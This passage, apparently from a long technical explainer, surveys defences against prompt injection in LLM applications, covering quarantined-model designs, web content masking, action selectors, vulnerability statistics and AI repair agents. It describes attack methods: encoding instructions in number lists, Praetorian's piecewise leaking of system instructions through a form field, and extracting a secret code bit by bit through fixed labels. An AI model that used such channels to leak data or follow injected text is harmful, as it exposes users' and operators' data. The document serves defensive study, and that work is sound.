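The quarantined model may return several values at once, but the developer has to cap the length of any list. A long list of whole numbers could spell out an instruction in character codes, such as 72 and 105 for "Hi", and the privileged model might decode it. A single number with hundreds of digits could do the same, which is a reason to set a range for every number too.

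Jacob and colleagues built three assistants with and without this protection. "Tasks completed" in the table refers to tests without an attack.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

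The shopping assistant had to find products in a simulated shop to match 500 customers' requests. The attacker added a false safety warning to one review to keep the assistant from choosing the right product. In the protected version, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

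The protected shopping assistant did as well as the unprotected one, but this is probably a weak test of whether scores can replace reviews. The simulated shop had no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o, and success depended on matching the requested features and price.

The calendar assistant arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. In each pair, one person was the user and the other was the attacker, who asked for private details from the user's calendar. In the protected version, the quarantined model turned each email thread into a short list of suggested times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. This suits the task because the privileged model needs little from the emails except times.

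Bug fixing was much harder. The assistant had to repair 180 real faults in open-source software, and each bug report contained an attacker's instruction to create an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined model read the report and returned the type of bug, the expected difficulty of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planning model, which never received the report, used these details to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which had received the report, returned only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then worked on a clean copy of the code.

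This arrangement reduced the number of successful repairs by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to how important the written explanation is in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to design the bug-fixing format.

The results in the table are zero because the design keeps the attacker's words from ever reaching the model that acts. These results cover only the attacks described above. Jacob and colleagues exclude deception, such as a bug report that points to the wrong file, but acknowledge that it can still make an assistant less useful.

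### The same method on web pages

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for assistants that use websites. The system replaces reviews, comments and other outside content with labelled placeholders before the assistant sees the page. The assistant can then ask a quarantined model a question about the content behind a placeholder and choose the type of answer.

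Each number must have a minimum and a maximum, and each list of choices can have at most ten options. The assistant can ask only five questions about each placeholder, which makes it harder to reconstruct hidden text letter by letter.

On ten purpose-built websites, three models completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the page had less clutter. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, a few tasks became impossible because they required free text, such as a contributor's name. The assistants regained their full success rate when the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved.

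In a separate test on GitLab, attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately labelled one piece of outside content as trusted, the rate with masking rose to 6%. Websites don't yet provide such labels. A model used to infer them missed 8.5% of the groups of outside content on GitLab, 5.8% on Booking.com and none on Reddit.

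### When the customer is the attacker

These designs assume that the user is trusted and protect that user from text written by other people. Willison states this assumption explicitly, and Jacob and colleagues make it in all three studies. The two-model design would not stop a dishonest customer of the shop, who types directly to the privileged model.

The shop can turn the arrangement round and treat the customer's message as the untrusted text:

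1. A model without tools reads the message and returns a typed record, such as the action `refund` and the order number 1182.
2. The host application checks the record, and checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.
3. Code that the shop's developers wrote carries out the action.
4. The host application sends a prewritten reply with the result filled in.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the core of this the action-selector pattern. The paper compares the model to a "switch" statement, which picks one of several prepared branches in a program. Its example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. The pattern doesn't need a privileged model, because ordinary code does the privileged work.

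Fixed replies can sound stiff. If the shop wants a model to write replies instead, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend first removing the customer's message from the prompt. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. One step turns the request into a database query, and the model that writes the answer receives only the query and its result. The protection fails if the query or result contains text the customer wrote, such as a delivery note on an old order.

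They consider a topic filter weaker, because a message that combines a question about furniture with an unrelated request may get past it.

### Praetorian and the form fields

Limiting the chat reply is not enough if the model also writes somewhere else. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes a test of an assistant for administrative tasks, such as adding users to a system. The model matched each request to a supported task and filled in the form for that task. The model couldn't write its own text in the chat window, which displayed a prewritten message asking the user to check the details.

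The model could, however, put any text into the form. Praetorian's testers made a request that counted as a supported task but led the model to fill the email field with an encoded piece of the developer's instructions. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers kept asking for the next piece until they had all the instructions. The chat window displayed its usual message each time. Other forms had the same weakness.

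The harm was small if the instructions held no secrets, but a saved form could also carry a script to an administrator's browser.

The prewritten messages did prevent leaks and embarrassing replies in the chat, so Praetorian goes too far in concluding that limiting what a model can say is meaningless if it can still act. The mistake was to leave the model's other outputs unrestricted. Form fields, search boxes and log entries also need limits if the model writes them.

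Among other measures, Praetorian recommends checking that an email field contains a valid email address. This check would have rejected the encoded text, though an attacker might still disguise a short piece of text as an address. The host application could also require the address to appear in the user's own message, so that the form would contain only what the user had already typed.

### Permitted replies that do harm

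A free-text field inside valid JSON needs the same care as any other free text. The Langroid agent's query plan had the right fields, but one of them contained a program. The host application still has to escape the field's text for the page that displays it, or pass it to the database as a parameter.

A permitted value can also be wrong. Nikolić et al. describe a user who asks an assistant to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The assistant can't read the masked project names, so it asks a quarantined model whether each project has that name and acts on the first "true". If an attacker's project has a name that misleads the quarantined model, the assistant invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić et al. suggest checking every project before acting and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

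Asking about each item separately limits the damage in other cases. A poisoned review can then change only its own score. If a kettle has 21 reviews and the assistant uses the median score, an attacker needs to control 11 of them to dictate the result.

Fixed choices can also leak secrets. If the model's prompt contains a confidential code, a customer might get the model to pick one label when the first bit is 1 and another when it is 0, then ask about the next bit. Using all five labels, each reply can carry about 2.3 bits, so 56 accurate replies could reveal a 128-bit code. Each reply would pass the check, so the only safe course is to keep the code out of the prompt.

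A permitted action can still have harmful effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that may only search for files and move them. An injection could combine these two seemingly harmless commands to find confidential files and put them on a public network drive. In the shop, `refund` is a legitimate action that costs money every time. The label should therefore only start a refund request, and ordinary code should check that the order exists, the courier reported a problem and nobody has already refunded the order. Database permissions and program-built addresses similarly limit what a valid record can do.

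### How much usefulness each limit costs

A fixed list is the most restrictive option because the assistant can handle only requests that the developers foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that it will turn away legitimate customers who ask for something else. For deliveries and returns, this may be a small loss because the shop already has a limited number of procedures. Customers can still describe their problem in their own words, which is much of the appeal of a language model.

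Using typed records does little harm when a task depends on a few facts, but a lot when it depends on an explanation. The calendar assistant performed just as well with typed records because it needed only times, while the bug-fixing assistant made a third fewer repairs because it needed to understand what had gone wrong. Handling a complaint about a damaged sofa probably falls between the two. The model can record the order number and the type of damage, but an employee may have to read the customer's account before deciding on compensation.

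A format with free-text fields restricts the model's output the least, because the model can still write anything in those fields. It also provides the least protection, though it keeps an attacker's words out of the number and label fields.

The shop can use different levels of restriction for different tasks, such as typed records for orders and refunds, and free text for advice about which kettle to buy. If the part that gives advice has no tools and no private data, and the page displays its replies as plain text, a customer who takes control of it can make it write something unrelated, such as a poem, but can't use it to get a refund.

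## How often these flaws are found and who has to fix them

A shop choosing between an assistant that writes freely and one that fills in fixed fields can't find out how often the first kind goes wrong, because nobody knows how many applications use a model or how many of them have been attacked. Researchers can count published flaws, but they then have to work out which ones involved a model.

### Flaws that need a model

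Ma and colleagues, whose collection includes the Langroid flaw, started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people who find flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for those components and found 2,888 unique records. Five researchers independently labelled each record, reconstructing how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

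Only 41 of the flaws, about 1.4%, needed a model. Another 75 were in software built around models but worked without one. In LiteLLM, for example, a library that passes requests to different models, an ordinary request parameter could control where the server sent a network request. In an earlier collection that Ma and colleagues cite, a similar share of flaws needed a model (11 of 1,229).

They sorted the 41 by what the software did with the model's output:

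| Use of the output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Ran it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Carried out a tool call | 7 |
| Displayed it | 4 |
| Parsed it or passed it to a handler | 3 |

The last group includes a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models. vLLM's code for reading tool calls from the model Qwen3-Coder allowed remote code execution, so a check on the finished tool call would have come too late.

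Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical, which is not very surprising since nearly half of them involve running generated code. Ma and colleagues also report that this share is higher than for other kinds of flaw, but they give different figures for the gap in the abstract and the main text, so only the direction of the difference is usable.

The count of 41 is probably too low even for these components, because the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. It is also a poor guide to how common these flaws are on websites, because vulnerability databases mostly list software that other people install and need to update. When a shop repairs a chatbot that only it runs, there is usually no public record.

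### Searching the code

He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, looked for flaws in source code instead of counting reports. Their tool uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program without running the program. Such tools usually start with what a user types, but TaintP2X starts with the model's reply:

1. It finds the places where a program calls a model, using a list of 97 common functions. A language model helps it recognise functions that developers have written around these.
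2. It traces the reply to any of 236 sensitive functions, such as those that run commands, open files or request web addresses.
3. A language model discards paths where users can't influence the prompt or where the program already checks the reply properly.

The tool found 27 of 35 known flaws. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz 7, partly because neither could set up many of the applications for testing.

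He et al. then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 fairly popular GitHub projects that called a model and contained a sensitive function. It reported 101 dangerous paths in 75 projects (1.6%). Of these, 74 led to code or system commands, 15 to files, 9 to network requests, 2 to emails and 1 to a database query.

The 1.6% is a rough guide. A separate breakdown in the paper gives 78 real flaws and 36 false alarms for the complete tool, which doesn't match the 101. The tool also missed 8 of the 35 known flaws, and its search of GitHub did not cover replies displayed in a browser. He and colleagues reported 40 problems to developers, who confirmed 7 and fixed 5. The confirmed count is a minimum, since a developer may ignore a correct report.

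One case was gpt-engineer, a tool that lets a model edit a program's files. It was supposed to keep the model inside one folder, so it put the folder's name in front of each path the model returned. But it didn't work out where the complete path led, so a path that started in the folder could still lead outside it. This is a well-known mistake in websites that accept file names from visitors.

### What the public records leave out

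Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "openai" and "langchain". The 295 advisories they found involved no new kind of coding mistake. The most common mistakes were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads stored data in a way that can run code. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

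An advisory lists the affected package, the severity and the type of weakness, but has no field for whether a model was involved. Two researchers therefore labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, using OWASP's 2025 list of risks and allowing several labels for each. They labelled 18 as prompt injection and 12 as improper output handling. Ten had both labels. The largest group, with 44 advisories, was supply chain, which covers flaws in the libraries and services an application depends on.

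These shares are much higher than Ma and colleagues' 1.4%. Shifat and colleagues sampled only packages used with language models, whereas Huntr's list also includes general machine-learning software. Shifat and colleagues also labelled the risks each advisory described, even if the attack would be possible without a model.

### OWASP's ranking

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For this one, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the project built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

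Some of these records may not describe actual incidents, because an entry in a vulnerability database shows that someone found a flaw, not necessarily that anyone exploited it.

Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third with support from both the vote and the incident record.

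Improper output handling ranked second in the OWASP LLM Top 10 in 2023, then fell to fifth and, in 2026, to tenth, according to a comparison of the three editions in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the category has widened to include control codes in terminals and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in a reply. Invicti attributes the fall to tenth to the other risks becoming more urgent. Because the ranking is relative, the fall doesn't show that fewer applications mishandle output.

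### Why so few prompt injections are on record

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. The count alone doesn't show this, because it could also be low if few people attacked or if victims didn't report attacks.

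Good defences are probably not the main reason, because ordinary applications often fail when researchers attack them. In 2023, Liu et al. attacked 36 applications and succeeded against 31. That evidence is old, but *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and Backes, 2026) still found that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually test, and that defences in the prompt and in the model had limited effect. Simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones. According to He et al., a significant portion of developers had no countermeasures.

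OWASP's explanation is more plausible for large companies. The newest models resist nearly all the attacks in some tests, and their makers have teams working on the problem. The explanation does not fit the many smaller applications whose developers have no such team.

There is better evidence that some cases are recorded under older categories. A vulnerability record usually names the coding mistake that let an attack do damage, rather than the prompt injection that let the attacker in. The entry for EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, gives an older category for mishandled output. Shifat and colleagues show an advisory classed as code injection that leaves out the role of prompts and generated text. Ma and colleagues needed five people to identify the flaws that involved a model because the records didn't reliably include that information. If OWASP's classifiers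 worked from such records, they would have put some prompt injections under other headings. Improper output handling could be undercounted in the same way, since a script in a model's reply may be recorded only as cross-site scripting.

Under-reporting almost certainly plays a part too, since companies can repair their own chatbots without telling anyone, but its size is unknown.

The risk may also be lower than the vote implies. The best-known attacks on Copilot were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims, and criminals may have easier ways to steal data. Low risk is hard to distinguish from under-reporting, because both would produce few records. Figures on attempted attacks would help to tell them apart, as would reports from companies that had to disclose every breach.

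On this evidence, misclassification and under-reporting explain the gap better than strong defences do, though there may also have been little real harm so far. That wouldn't be much reassurance to the shop if its assistant can issue refunds, because an attacker needs only one application that pays out.

### Ordinary flaws or a problem with no cure?

One view is that these are ordinary application flaws with a new source of untrusted input. OWASP's *LLM02*, from the 2023 list, advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and check what it sends to other parts of the application. Shi and colleagues also describe models as a new source of untrusted input for functions that were already sensitive, and Shifat and colleagues' finding that the coding mistakes are old ones supports this view. On this view, the application's developer is responsible, because the developer wrote the code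 that runs the query or displays the reply.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a different view in December 2025, when it published David C's argument that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, cannot be completely fixed. According to Respan, OWASP also says in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

The two views mostly concern different parts of the same attack, and MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for each. CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when an application uses a model's output without checking it properly. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", applies when an application builds a prompt so that the model can't distinguish the developer's instructions from someone else's text. Neither is among the ten most common weaknesses in the 295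 advisories Shifat and colleagues studied.

The shop can often fix the output side completely, for instance by escaping every reply on the chat page. For the input side, nobody has found a method that always neutralizes a stranger's text in a prompt, although the term "improper neutralization" suggests that a proper method exists.

The disagreement matters most when an application has to act on the meaning of text from strangers. Suppose the shop lets a model read complaints and decide who gets a refund. The host application can check that the order exists and cap the amount, but sanitizing the text won't remove a false claim about a broken kettle. Treating the model like any other user doesn't settle this case, because the shop wouldn't let a customer approve their own refund. The shop has to give the decision to someone else or accept some losses.

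Under both views, whoever builds the application still has to do most of the work. The model's maker can make a successful injection less likely, but it can't change the permissions on the shop's database. Invicti quotes similar advice from OWASP's 2026 document: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

Libraries complicate this because a shop may not have written the code that runs the model's output. The projects' documentation or existing advisories already covered some of the paths that He and colleagues decided not to report. A shop can learn of the danger from a warning in the documentation, but it still has to deal with it.

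### Can AI tools make the repairs?

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They tried 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models on the 41 flaws that needed a model and the 75 that didn't. Two of the tools handle only Python, so they attempted fewer flaws. A repair counted as successful only if the software could still be built, blocked every test attack and kept its normal functions. The test attacks fed prepared malicious output to the software, so the results didn't depend on whether a model could be tricked in a given run.

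The combinations repaired an average of 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model, compared with 36.6% of the others. The developers' own repairs were also larger for the flaws that needed a model, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the others.

Models varied widely around this average. With the repair tool OpenHands, GPT-4o fixed 3 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, with fix rates of 53.7% and 56.0%. That model is now about a year old, so the best current models may well do better.

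It repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, but only 5 of the 18 involving queries, tool calls or display. Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws involving generated code are easier to fix because the dangerous function, such as `exec`, is easy to find. Making a database or chat page safe without breaking it takes more judgement.

Ma and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for the lower success rate. When they adjusted separately for the repair tool, programming language, severity and year, the odds of repairing a flaw that needed a model stayed 40% to 44% lower. Adjusting for everything together reduced the difference to about 22%, and they give no margin of error for that figure, so the extra difficulty is less certain than they suggest.

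Many failed repairs left an attack open, while others broke a legitimate function. One flaw in LlamaIndex let generated SQL create files on the server through the ATTACH command. An agent tried to fix it by blocking the word, but this also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead used SQLite's permission system to refuse the action itself.

In another case, ChuanhuChatGPT displayed the model's HTML without sanitising it. The agent added escaping to the usual route for messages but missed a second one, where an attack still worked. The developers had restored sanitising at the point of display, which every message passes through. A developer who asks an agent to fix a flaw should check where it puts the protection, and test ordinary requests as well as attacks.

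### Who accepts a report

A researcher who finds such a flaw has to persuade someone to accept the report. Major vendors generally judge a report by what the attacker gains, and Microsoft and Google both treat an injection that only changes the output as a content issue.

These rules are reasonable for deciding what to pay for, but they also affect the public record. A researcher has less reason to document an injection that earns nothing, and more reason to look for a way to steal an email or run a script in someone else's browser. The report is then likely to describe the theft or the script, and a database may list the flaw under the older name.

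The vendors' schemes also cover only their own products. If the shop's assistant reveals a stranger's address, a researcher who finds this has to tell the shop, even if the model came from OpenAI or Google. The shop needs a published contact for such reports and someone who can change the database permissions.
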